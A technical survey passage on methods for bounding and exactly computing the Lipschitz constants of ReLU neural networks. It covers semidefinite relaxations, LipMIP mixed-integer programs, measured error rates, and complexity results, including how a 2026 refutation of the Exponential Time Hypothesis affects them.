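The time for one layer grows by a factor of about seven when the width doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. The deep networks took much less time only because Fazlyab and colleagues split them into five-layer pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. The bound for the 500-layer network is a product of 100 numbers, so if each were 5 percent too large, the product would be about 130 times too large. The error can be larger still, because the true constant of the whole network can be smaller than the product of the pieces' true constants.

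### Tighter bounds at order 1

Order 1 can use more facts about the ReLU than the slope inequality. The polynomial description of a neuron's input $z$ and output $y$, namely $y\ge0$, $y-z\ge0$ and $y(y-z)=0$, brings the biases back. The product of any two nonnegative quantities is nonnegative, even if they belong to different neurons. In the dead-zone network, the product $y_1y_2\ge0$ gives

$$(y_1-y_2)^2\le y_1^2+y_2^2=y_1(x-1)+y_2(-x-1)\le(y_1-y_2)\,x.$$

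The equality uses $y_i^2=y_iz_i$, and the last step uses the biases of $-1$. Since $f(0)=0$, this proves $|f(x)-f(0)|\le|x|$, whereas LipSDP only gives $2|x|$.

In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023), Ebihara, Dai and colleagues include all such products for networks with one hidden layer. Their method uses copositive matrices, the symmetric matrices $Q$ with $q^\top Qq\ge0$ for every vector $q$ without negative entries. If $q$ lists the number 1 and all the quantities $y_j$ and $y_j-z_j$, every copositive $Q$ gives a valid inequality. Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is a hard problem, so the program uses only matrices with nonnegative entries, which amounts to adding up products of pairs. Ebihara and colleagues prove that, for the values at a single input, these products imply the correct form of the pairwise rule behind LipSDP-Network.

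They bound the largest change in the output when the input moves by at most $\varepsilon$ from a given point $x_0$. They call this the local Lipschitz constant, although it is a distance rather than a ratio and covers only changes from $x_0$. It is the right quantity for certifying $x_0$, but each input needs its own program.

The dual program also provides a test of exactness. If its optimal matrix has rank 1, the bound is exact and the matrix contains an input that attains it. This is the simplest case of the flat-rank test.

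The full program for the MNIST network with 500 neurons is too large to solve. In the ball of Euclidean radius 0.1 around one image, however, all but 26 neurons stay either on or off. Neurons that stay on are linear there and those that stay off output zero, so only 26 ReLUs are needed to reproduce the network exactly in the ball. The reduced program took 2,289 seconds and bounded the change in output by 0.1416. The solution matrix had rank 1, and the input it contained changed the output by exactly this amount. Altering the predicted class would take a change of more than 0.1485, so the image is certified. The radius is small compared with the image's Euclidean length of about 10.

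Another way to improve order 1 keeps LipSDP's comparison of two inputs and searches for further inequalities between the differences. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, characterize all quadratic inequalities that the differences of $n$ ReLUs satisfy. There is one copositivity condition for each combination of on/off states at the two inputs, so $4^n$ in total. Among the consequences is a valid inequality for pairs of neurons:

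$$(d_1-d_2)^2+2v_1v_2\ge0,$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the differences in what the neurons receive. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ have the same sign, so do $v_1$ and $v_2$, and both terms are nonnegative. If the signs differ, $v_1v_2$ is at least $d_1d_2$, and the left side is at least $d_1^2+d_2^2$.

On a network with three inputs, two hidden layers and three ReLUs in total, LipSDP gave an upper bound of 1.2528 in 0.3 seconds, and adding the pair inequality did not change it. The complete set of constraints, with copositivity again replaced by a condition that solvers can handle, gave 1.1817 in 3.6 seconds. Sampling ten million random pairs of inputs gave a lower bound that agrees with 1.1817 to four decimals.

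The formal constant of this network, found by trying its eight activation patterns, is also 1.1817, so the complete set removed the whole relaxation error. It cannot give a bound below the formal constant on any network, because the biases do not appear in inequalities between differences. The method is also limited to very small networks, since it needs 64 conditions for three neurons and about a million for ten.

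### Larger networks

In LipSDP's matrix for a deep network, each layer shares nonzero blocks only with the layers next to it. The pairs of neighbouring layers form cliques with the running intersection property, so one can replace the large matrix condition with a smaller condition for each pair without weakening the bound. This is called chordal decomposition, and *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* credits Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021) with applying it to LipSDP.

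A 2024 method by Zi Wang and co-authors avoids interior-point solvers by rewriting the semidefinite program as an eigenvalue minimization. The automatic differentiation tools used to train networks can then compute the descent directions. Any multipliers give a valid bound after correcting for a negative eigenvalue, so the method can stop early. According to Vahedi Noori and colleagues, this line of work has been extended to ImageNet networks.

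The ECLipsE methods process the network one layer at a time. For ReLU layers, they start with $M_0=I$ and compute

$$M_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac14\,\Lambda_iA_iM_{i-1}^{-1}A_i^\top\Lambda_i,$$

where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_i$ contains the multipliers of layer $i$. The matrix $M_i$ has a direct meaning. The slope inequalities imply $v_i^\top M_iv_i\le\|h\|^2$, so all differences that layer $i$ can produce lie in an ellipsoid. At the end, the bound is

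$$L=\sqrt{c^\top M_m^{-1}c}.$$

If the multipliers are the same, this is LipSDP's bound. But LipSDP chooses all multipliers together, while ECLipsE fixes each layer's multipliers before moving to the next layer. To choose them well, ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program that also accounts for the next layer's weights. The size of each program depends only on two consecutive layers, so the total time grows linearly with depth.

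A faster version, ECLipsE-Gen-CF, solves no semidefinite programs. It uses a single multiplier per layer, given by $2/\lambda_{\max}(A_iM_{i-1}^{-1}A_i^\top)$. On the ramp network, this multiplier is 1 and the resulting bound is $\sqrt2$, which lies between the layer product of 2 and the exact value of 1. The small program gives the exact value because it takes the outgoing weights into account.

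*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* extends the approach to a ball around a given input. The diagonal entries of $A_iM_{i-1}^{-1}A_i^\top$ are squared bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the neurons' inputs. Multiplying such a bound by the ball's radius gives the range of that neuron's input, which may show that the neuron stays on or off. The narrower slope intervals then tighten the bounds for later layers. As with LiPopt's narrowed slopes, this does not help the dead-zone network on the interval from $-2$ to 2, where the bound stays at 2.

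Part of the improvement over the layer product needs no semidefinite program. In Kuang and colleagues' MNIST test, rescaling the neurons alone achieved a good part of the improvement that the semidefinite method ECLipsE gave. The remaining difference nearly disappeared for networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

### Training for a tight bound

Pauli and colleagues use LipSDP's condition during training to keep the network's Lipschitz bound small. Their procedure alternates between ordinary gradient steps on the training loss and a semidefinite program that adjusts a copy of the weights to satisfy the condition. The multipliers stay fixed because the condition is not jointly linear in the weights and multipliers. One version includes the Lipschitz bound in the loss, and the other makes the copy of the weights satisfy a chosen bound at every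 stage of training. Solving a new semidefinite program in each round slows training.

Kuang and colleagues (2026) change the network so that the crude layer-product bound becomes tight. They replace the ReLU with the pair $(\cos x,\sin x)$. As $x$ changes, this point moves around a circle at constant speed, so a neuron can never be dead or partly switched off.

The pair also makes biases unnecessary. A sum of shifted sines such as $\sin x+\sin(x+\pi)$ is zero everywhere, but its layer product is 2, because the product ignores the shift of $\pi$. Written with cosines and sines, every shifted sine becomes a weighted sum of $\cos x$ and $\sin x$:

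$$\sin(x+b)=\sin b\,\cos x+\cos b\,\sin x.$$

In the example, the weights of the two terms sum to zero, and the layer product is also zero. The weights now contain the information that LipSDP could not use when it was in the biases. Training also adjusts a scale for each neuron, which removes the excess caused by poor scaling.

When the layer product was limited, these networks had a lower classification loss than four established Lipschitz-bounded designs at most of the limits tested. Kuang and colleagues also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a norm learned during training. These autoencoders had the lowest reconstruction error at every compression level, 12 to 24 percent below that of principal component analysis, the standard linear method. This approach requires training a new network and cannot tighten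 the bound of an existing ReLU network.

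## Exact computation with mixed-integer programs, and how hard the problem is

The relaxations so far leave open how far their bounds lie above the true constant, but for networks small enough to solve, this gap can be measured with an exact method. LipMIP, a mixed-integer program by Jordan and Dimakis, computes the local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network on a bounded region, using a 0-1 variable for each neuron's on/off state. It works for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms and is exact for networks in general position, which almost all networks are. For the shifted-identity network it returns 2 on any region around $x=1$, as the full polynomial problem does.

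### Three operators

LipMIP uses three operators to represent both the forward pass, which computes the neurons' values, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient. An affine operator computes $Wx+b$. A conditional operator turns a neuron's input $z$ into its state $a$, which is 1 for positive $z$, 0 for negative $z$ and either value at $z=0$. A switch operator multiplies a number by a state.

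The forward pass alternates the three. Layer $i$ receives $z_i=A_ix_{i-1}+b_i$, the conditional operator produces the states $a_i$, and the switch operator produces the outputs $x_i=a_iz_i$, entry by entry. The backward pass starts from the output weights $c$ and needs only switch and affine operators, because the states are already known:

$$h_m=\mathrm{diag}(a_m)\,c,\qquad h_i=\mathrm{diag}(a_i)\,A_{i+1}^\top h_{i+1},\qquad \nabla f=A_1^\top h_1.$$

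The last step is to encode the norm, which for the largest-coordinate norm requires the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Since $|g|=\mathrm{ReLU}(g)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-g)$, this uses the same operators. Each entry therefore needs its own 0-or-1 variable for its sign, unless the sign cannot change on the region. A network for MNIST can have 784 of these variables in addition to those for its neurons.

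Affine operators are already linear equations. The other two become linear inequalities once one knows numbers $l\le0\le u$ between which their input always lies. For the conditional operator two inequalities are enough:

$$l\,(1-a)\;\le\; z\;\le\; u\,a.$$

The constraints force $z$ to lie between 0 and $u$ if $a=1$, and between $l$ and 0 if $a=0$. The version printed in the paper's appendix would exclude valid inputs. On the interval from $-2$ to 2, it would let the first neuron of the dead-zone network be off only at $x=0$, although that neuron is off for every $x<1$. This is presumably an error in the text, since the published LipMIP values are consistent with the sampled lower bounds.

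For the switch operator $y=av$, with $v$ between $l$ and $u$, there are four inequalities:

$$l\,a\le y\le u\,a,\qquad v-u(1-a)\le y\le v-l(1-a).$$

With $a=0$ the first pair forces $y=0$, and with $a=1$ the second pair forces $y=v$.

The numbers $l$ and $u$ come from interval arithmetic over the region, first forward for the neurons' inputs and then backward for the entries of the gradient. If an interval shows that a neuron is always on or always off, its state is a constant and the program needs one fewer variable. Adding up the largest absolute values that the intervals allow for the gradient's entries, without solving the program, gives the bound of Fast-Lip, the 2018 method mentioned in connection with LiPopt.

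The method needs a bounded region because $l$ and $u$ must be finite, but in principle it can still compute global constants. For one hidden layer, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* gives an explicit box that meets every linear piece of the network, so the local constant on that box is the global one. The box extends to $2^B$ in each direction, where $B=4d^2(d+1)(N+1)$ for $d$ inputs and a network that takes $N$ bits to write down, which is too large for any solver to handle. For random networks with ten inputs, Jordan and Dimakis settled for a box of radius 1,000.

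### The linear relaxation on the dead-zone network

If every 0-or-1 variable is allowed to take any value between 0 and 1, the mixed-integer program becomes a linear program, whose optimum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis call this bound LipLP.

For the dead-zone network on the interval from $-R$ to $R$ with $R>1$, both neurons receive values between $-(R+1)$ and $R-1$. The slope is $a_1+a_2$, and the left inequality of the conditional operator gives

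$$a_1\le\frac{R+x}{R+1},\qquad a_2\le\frac{R-x}{R+1}.$$

Adding them eliminates $x$, and the bound is

$$\frac{2R}{R+1}.$$

The program reaches it at $x=0$ with $a_1=a_2=R/(R+1)$.

| Inputs from $-R$ to $R$ | Order 1, one inequality per slope | Order 1, two inequalities per slope | LipLP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R=2$ | 1.894 | 1.600 | 1.333 | 1 |
| $R=5$ | 1.981 | 1.923 | 1.667 | 1 |
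| $R=10$ | 1.995 | 1.980 | 1.818 | 1 |

The linear program beats the semidefinite one because the interval bounds bring in products of constraints that the order-1 program lacks. Since $1-a\ge0$ and $z-l\ge0$, the product $(1-a)(z-l)$ is nonnegative, and adding $az\ge0$ to it gives $z\ge l(1-a)$. The four switch inequalities are likewise the four products of $a$ or $1-a$ with $v-l$ or $u-v$.

When each slope is described by two inequalities, the order-1 program includes the constraint $E[az]\ge0$ but no constraint from the product of $1-a$ and $z-l$. Adding that product for both neurons lowers the bound from 1.6 to $\tfrac43$ at $R=2$. HR-2 reached the same value once bounds on the neurons' inputs were added.

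The advantage does not hold for every network. One exception is the three-input network that computes the largest input minus the smallest, on any box centred at the origin. At the origin all three neurons receive 0, so the relaxation can set every state to $\tfrac12$, which makes the gradient zero. But each gradient entry can range from $-1$ to 1, so its relaxed absolute value can be as large as 1 even when the entry is 0. LipLP therefore gives 3, while the true constant is 2. The order-1 semidefinite program with free slopes gives 2.60, because it constrains the products of steps and slopes jointly.

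### Branch and bound

To get from the relaxation to the exact value, a mixed-integer solver picks a variable with a fractional value, solves one linear program with that variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and repeats this on the parts that remain open. It discards a part if the linear program has no solution or if its bound is no better than a value already found. On the dead-zone network with $R=2$ the search is short:

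| States fixed | Bound from the linear program |
|---|---|
| none | $\tfrac43$ |
| $a_1=0$ | 1 |
| $a_1=1$ | $\tfrac43$ |
| $a_1=1,\ a_2=0$ | 1 |
| $a_1=1,\ a_2=1$ | no solution |

The first split does not improve the overall bound, since the part with $a_1=1$ still allows $a_2=\tfrac13$. The second split finishes the proof, because having both neurons on would require $x$ to be at least 1 and at most $-1$. A solver that recomputed the intervals after fixing $a_1=1$ would finish one step earlier. The input would then lie between 1 and 2, so the second neuron would receive a value between $-3$ and $-2$ and could only be off.

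The largest bound among the open parts is valid at any point during the solve, so stopping after the first split gives $\tfrac43$, which is loose but correct.

Mixed-integer solvers also work with rounded numbers. If a solver treats $a=10^{-5}$ as zero and the upper bound $u$ is 1,000, a neuron that counts as off may still receive 0.01. The answer is then slightly looser but still valid, which is another reason to keep the region small and the intervals narrow.

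### Errors measured against exact values

Exact values make it possible to measure each method's error, which was not possible in the earlier experiments. Jordan and Dimakis trained 20 networks to tell the MNIST digits 1 and 7 apart. Each had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 20 neurons and two outputs. For each network, they bounded the local Lipschitz constant in the largest-coordinate norm over 20 randomly placed boxes of radius 0.1.

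A second set of 20 networks had ten inputs and was trained on an artificial task of classifying 2,000 random points. For these networks, the region was the whole unit cube. The paper is inconsistent about whether they had 70 or 80 hidden neurons. All experiments ran on an 8-core desktop computer, and the solver Gurobi used at most two threads.

| Method | Kind of result | Time, MNIST | Mean error, MNIST | Time, artificial data | Mean error, artificial data |
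|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 1,000 inputs | lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 20.6 s | −37% | 1.8 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69.2 s | 0 | 38.8 s | 0 |
| LipLP | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| LipSDP-Network, converted | see below | 20.6 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| SeqLip | estimate | 0.02 s | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
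| Layer product, converted | upper bound | under 1 ms | +213% | under 1 ms | +997% |

SeqLip, a 2018 heuristic by Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman, treats the network layer by layer and searches greedily for the worst activation pattern.

Sampling did worse here than the earlier comparisons might suggest. With 1,000 samples on a small box, it fell short of the true value by 42 percent on average, whereas He and Xiao's 200,000 samples on shallow MNIST networks had come within a fraction of a percent of the formal constant.

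On MNIST, LipLP took a third of a percent of LipMIP's time and overestimated the Lipschitz constant by 39 percent. On the artificial data it was hardly better than plain interval arithmetic. A likely explanation is that over a region as large as the whole unit cube, most neurons can switch on or off, the intervals widen from layer to layer, and the inequalities built from them exclude little.

The values in the LipSDP row are not guaranteed to be upper bounds, because Jordan and Dimakis ran LipSDP-Network, a variant that Pauli and colleagues later showed to be invalid. The valid variant, LipSDP-Neuron, has fewer multipliers to choose from, so its bound is at least as large. LipSDP also bounds the global constant, while the exact values are local. Converting from the Euclidean norm multiplies the bound by 28 for MNIST but only by $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ for the artificial data, which probably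 accounts for much of the difference between the two columns.

Jordan and Dimakis repeated the experiment with distances between inputs measured by the sum of absolute differences, where the constant is the largest single entry of the gradient. LipSDP's error on the MNIST networks was then 16,147 percent, mostly because the conversion again multiplied its bound by 28. No factor is necessary in this norm, because the Euclidean distance between two inputs never exceeds the sum of absolute differences. Without the factor, the error would have been about 480 percent.

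They also used exact values to study training, on networks with two inputs and 80 hidden neurons. The constants grew during training, and so did the absolute errors of the other methods. Training with a penalty on the squared weights produced larger constants than training without one, although such a penalty might be expected to keep them small. Adversarial training, which replaces training inputs with slightly altered ones chosen to raise the loss, produced the smallest constants. With a loose upper bound, one could not tell whether such differences came from the networks or from the bound.

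### One program for all pairs of classes

Chen and colleagues solved a separate semidefinite program for each pair of classes, but LipMIP can include the choice of pair in the optimization. The gradient of a weighted sum of scores is linear in the weights, so the backward pass can start from variable output weights instead of fixed ones. Jordan and Dimakis let these weights range over all mixtures of single scores and differences of two scores, a set described by a few linear inequalities.

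The optimum is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant of every score difference, so it can certify inputs against all other classes at once. The certified radius can be smaller than with a separate constant for each pair of classes, since the pair with the largest constant determines the optimum.

### Quadratic and specialized versions

LipMIP does not cover the Euclidean norm, whose unit ball no finite set of linear inequalities describes. Sbihi and colleagues allow quadratic constraints and objectives, which handles the Euclidean norm along with the other two. Their program sends the step $t$ forward through the network, where LipMIP sends the output weights backward:

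$$w_1=A_1t,\qquad w_{i+1}=A_{i+1}\,\mathrm{diag}(a_i)\,w_i,\qquad x_i=a_i(A_ix_{i-1}+b_i),\qquad \left(a_i-\tfrac12\right)(A_ix_{i-1}+b_i)\ge0.$$

Products of vectors are again entrywise, and the last affine map produces the outputs. The objective is the norm of the resulting change in the outputs, or its square for the Euclidean norm.

This is essentially the polynomial problem of Chen and colleagues, with $a$ declared as a binary variable instead of constrained by $a(a-1)=0$. The program keeps the products of variables, so the formulation itself needs no precomputed intervals. Sbihi and colleagues expect solvers to exploit the quadratic structure when computing bounds, but they ran no experiments, so it is unknown how large a network the formulation can handle.

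Other work replaces the general-purpose solver. LipBaB (Bhowmick and co-authors, 2021) runs its own branch and bound over activation patterns, bounding the gradient on each branch, and can compute the exact constant in any $p$-norm. Zhouxing Shi and co-authors (2022) bound the gradient by passing linear upper and lower bounds through the backward pass, then split the problem to tighten the result. Their method handles much larger networks than the exact methods do, but it usually gives only an upper bound.

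### Branching and higher orders

Branch and bound and the moment hierarchy remove the same kind of error. In the dead-zone network, both must rule out the case where the two neurons are on together. Branch and bound does this by branching on $a_1=a_2=1$ and finding it infeasible. The order-2 certificate does it by multiplying the slope constraints by $(u_1+u_2-1)^2$, which is zero when exactly one neuron is on.

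One can turn any finished search into a Putinar certificate of order $k+1$ if no part of the search has more than $k$ fixed variables and the constraints are LipMIP's linear inequalities together with $a_j^2=a_j$. Each part has a product with a factor $a_j$ for every variable fixed to 1 and $1-a_j$ for every variable fixed to 0. These products add up to 1, because each split replaces a product $P$ with $Pa_j$ and $P(1-a_j)$. Within a part, nonnegative multiples of the linear inequalities prove the bound. Multiplying each part's proof by the square of its product and adding the results gives the certificate.

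On this example the hierarchy does better than the search above, which fixes two variables and so yields order 3, whereas order 2 is already exact. But a full relaxation of order $k+1$ contains every product of up to $k+1$ variables, while a search with $k$ fixed variables per part involves only the products that arise in its branches. If a few neurons determine the answer, branching finds them one at a time. If hundreds of neurons each contribute a little, the number of parts grows exponentially, and a single semidefinite program that treats all of them at once may give the better bound in the same time.

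Which effect dominates on trained networks is an open empirical question. Jordan and Dimakis cite LiPopt but did not run it, and the experiments of Latorre and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues do not include LipMIP. The published results are also hard to compare because the networks differ in depth and only LipMIP's answer is exact. LipMIP took about a minute for 60 hidden neurons on small boxes, while HR-2 took 5.7 hours for 500 hidden neurons and gave a bound at most 55 percent too high. The random (40, 40, 10) networks in Chen and colleagues' experiments have only 50 hidden neurons, so an exact program might show how much of the gap between their upper and lower bounds comes from the sampling.

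### NP-hardness and approximation

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* extends this result to every $p$-norm. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the constant exactly for all networks.

With two hidden layers even a rough approximation is hard. The proof by Jordan and Dimakis starts from the problem of finding the largest independent set in a graph, that is, the largest set of nodes with no edge between any two of them. They build a network with one input $x_i$ per node. The first hidden layer sends each input through

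$$\psi(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-1,$$

which is the ramp network shifted down by 1, so its values run from $-1$ to 1. In the second hidden layer, the neuron for node $i$ receives

$$\psi(x_i)-\sum_{j}\psi(x_j)-(n_i+1-\epsilon),$$

where $j$ runs over the $n_i$ neighbours of node $i$ and $\epsilon$ is small. The $n_i+1$ terms with $\psi$ contribute at most 1 each. The neuron can therefore be on only if $x_i$ is close to 1 or above it and every neighbour's input is close to $-1$ or below it. Two neighbouring nodes cannot both meet this condition, so the neurons that are on always form an independent set.

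The output adds up the second-layer neurons, each divided by $n_i+1$. An active neuron contributes exactly 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries if all its inputs lie on the sloping part of $\psi$. The signs prevent contributions from cancelling. The Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_\infty$ norm therefore equals the size of the largest independent set.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate that size within a factor $N^{1-c}$ for a graph with $N$ nodes and any fixed $c>0$. The same limit holds for the Lipschitz constant of a network with $N$ inputs. For 784 inputs, even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of a few hundred would be remarkable.

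The construction also shows how much the biases can matter. In a complete graph, where every two nodes are neighbours, the largest independent set has one node, so the network's constant is 1. If the slopes can vary freely, all $N$ second-layer neurons may be on together. Every input then has a gradient entry of size $(N-2)/N$, which makes the formal constant $N-2$ for $N\ge3$. With 100 nodes, every method that ignores biases returns at least 98, although the true constant is 1.

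The hardness result does not contradict the fixed-factor guarantee for order-1 semidefinite bounds, which covers only one hidden layer and the formal constant.

Jordan and Dimakis also note that, unless NP = coNP, some networks have no short proof of their exact Lipschitz constant. An input with a large gradient is a short proof that the constant is at least a given number, but deciding whether a given number is an upper bound is coNP-complete. This limit applies to both branch-and-bound searches and sum-of-squares certificates.

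### Networks with few inputs

The number of activation patterns that occur can be far smaller than $2^n$. With one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and $d$ inputs, each neuron switches on or off across a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes cut the input space into at most about $n^d$ pieces. A hundred neurons on two inputs give at most 5,051 pieces, compared with about $10^{30}$ conceivable patterns.

For deeper networks, an algorithm can list the linear pieces layer by layer. It cuts each piece of the first $k$ layers along the kinks of the next layer, uses a linear program to check which parts have full dimension, and stores the linear function on each. With $m$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons, this takes about $n^{md}$ steps. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm among the pieces. Because the algorithm discards lower-dimensional pieces, it is exact without assuming general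 position. For the shifted-identity network, it finds two pieces, each with slope 1.

Because of the exponent, doubling the width of a network with ten inputs and one hidden layer multiplies the work by about 1,000. An algorithm whose running time is some function of $d$ times a polynomial in the network's size would avoid this, and a problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. The standard evidence against fixed-parameter tractability is W[1]-hardness, which means that a fixed-parameter algorithm for the problem would yield one for finding $k$ mutually connected nodes in a graph, with $k$ as the parameter.

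Computing the Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, and each additional layer moves the problem up a hierarchy of presumably harder classes. For two or more hidden layers, approximating the constant within any constant factor is also W[1]-hard. The problem remains NP-hard when the number of inputs is fixed and the depth grows.

The basic construction behind these proofs turns a graph whose nodes have $k$ colours into a network with one hidden layer and $k$ inputs, one for each colour. The value of each input selects a node of its colour. The nodes are assigned whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so the sum of two inputs identifies a pair of nodes. Neurons that depend only on this sum can then increase the output for exactly the pairs joined by an edge. The network's maximum is $k+\binom k2$ if the graph has $k$ nodes of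 different colours that are all joined to each other, and at least 1 lower if it does not.

### Convex networks

A restriction on the weights changes the picture. If a network has one hidden layer and no negative outgoing weights, its function is convex, and one can move the outgoing weights inside the ReLUs to get

$$f(x)=\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x+b_i).$$

Its biases do not affect the global constant, because they are negligible far from the origin and the activation patterns that occur there include one with the largest gradient norm of all $2^n$ patterns. The formal constant therefore equals the true one, and LipSDP's bound is at most 1.253 times the true Euclidean constant.

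The constant is also the largest value of $\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top t)$ over steps $t$ of length 1. If length is measured in the $\ell_1$ norm, it is enough to check the $2d$ steps along the coordinate axes, so the problem is easy. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it is enough to check the $2^d$ steps with entries $\pm 1$, which takes time exponential in the number of inputs and linear in the number of neurons.

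The Euclidean ball has no such finite list of candidates. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, prove that the problem is W[1]-hard for every rational $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, including the Euclidean case $p = 2$. They list three independent proofs of the Euclidean case from about the same time, one of them by an automated AI pipeline.

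An approximate answer can still be computed when there are few inputs. If $g$ is the steepest gradient and $t$ makes an angle $\theta$ with it, the sum above is at least $\|g\|\cos\theta$. The answer is therefore within 1 percent if at least one of the directions tried is within 0.1415 radians of $g$. With two inputs, 23 evenly spaced directions are enough, however many neurons the network has. With $d$ inputs, the number of directions grows like $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/2}$ for a relative error of $\varepsilon$, the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as in the best algorithm that Das and colleagues cite.

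### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Several of these papers also contain lower bounds on running times. They rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of clauses with three literals each can be true. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for $n$ variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c>0$. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof by one of its AI models that this is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time as

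$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent still grows almost as fast as $n$, but its ratio to $n$ tends to zero, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

The refutation of ETH removes the support for every claim that no algorithm is much faster than listing the pieces. ETH had implied that any algorithm for the Lipschitz constant needs about $n^{\Omega(d)}$ steps, and that the same holds for convex networks in the Euclidean norm. These lower bounds may still be true, as Fortnow points out for consequences of ETH in general. Nobody has found a faster algorithm for Lipschitz constants, but ETH can no longer be used to rule one out.

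The NP-hardness results imply intractability if P ≠ NP, so the failure of ETH does not affect them. The W[1]-hardness proofs are reductions, which hold regardless of any hypothesis. They imply intractability if W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithms, which is a weaker assumption than ETH. The lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* show that ETH would rule out a fixed-parameter algorithm for cliques, but they do not show the converse. The failure of ETH therefore removes one argument for the weaker assumption but does not otherwise affect it.

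| Result | Assumption | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact constant is NP-hard, one hidden layer | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Any constant-factor approximation is NP-hard, two or more hidden layers | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Exact constant is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs | no fixed-parameter algorithm for W[1]-hard problems | stands |
| Listing the linear pieces is essentially optimal | ETH | proof no longer applies |
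| For convex networks, the number of steps must grow like $(1/\varepsilon)^{\Omega(d)}$ with the accuracy | ETH | proof no longer applies |

Jordan and Dimakis state their inapproximability theorem under ETH, but their reduction starts from independent sets, and the result they use about independent sets needs only P ≠ NP. Das and colleagues accordingly list the approximation problem for this depth as NP-hard.

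The new algorithm does not make Lipschitz constants faster to compute in practice. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers that add up to a given total, because translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A Lipschitz problem contains weighted sums of the same kind. The algorithm is also far from usable on 3-SAT itself. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it amounts to trying all assignments on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.
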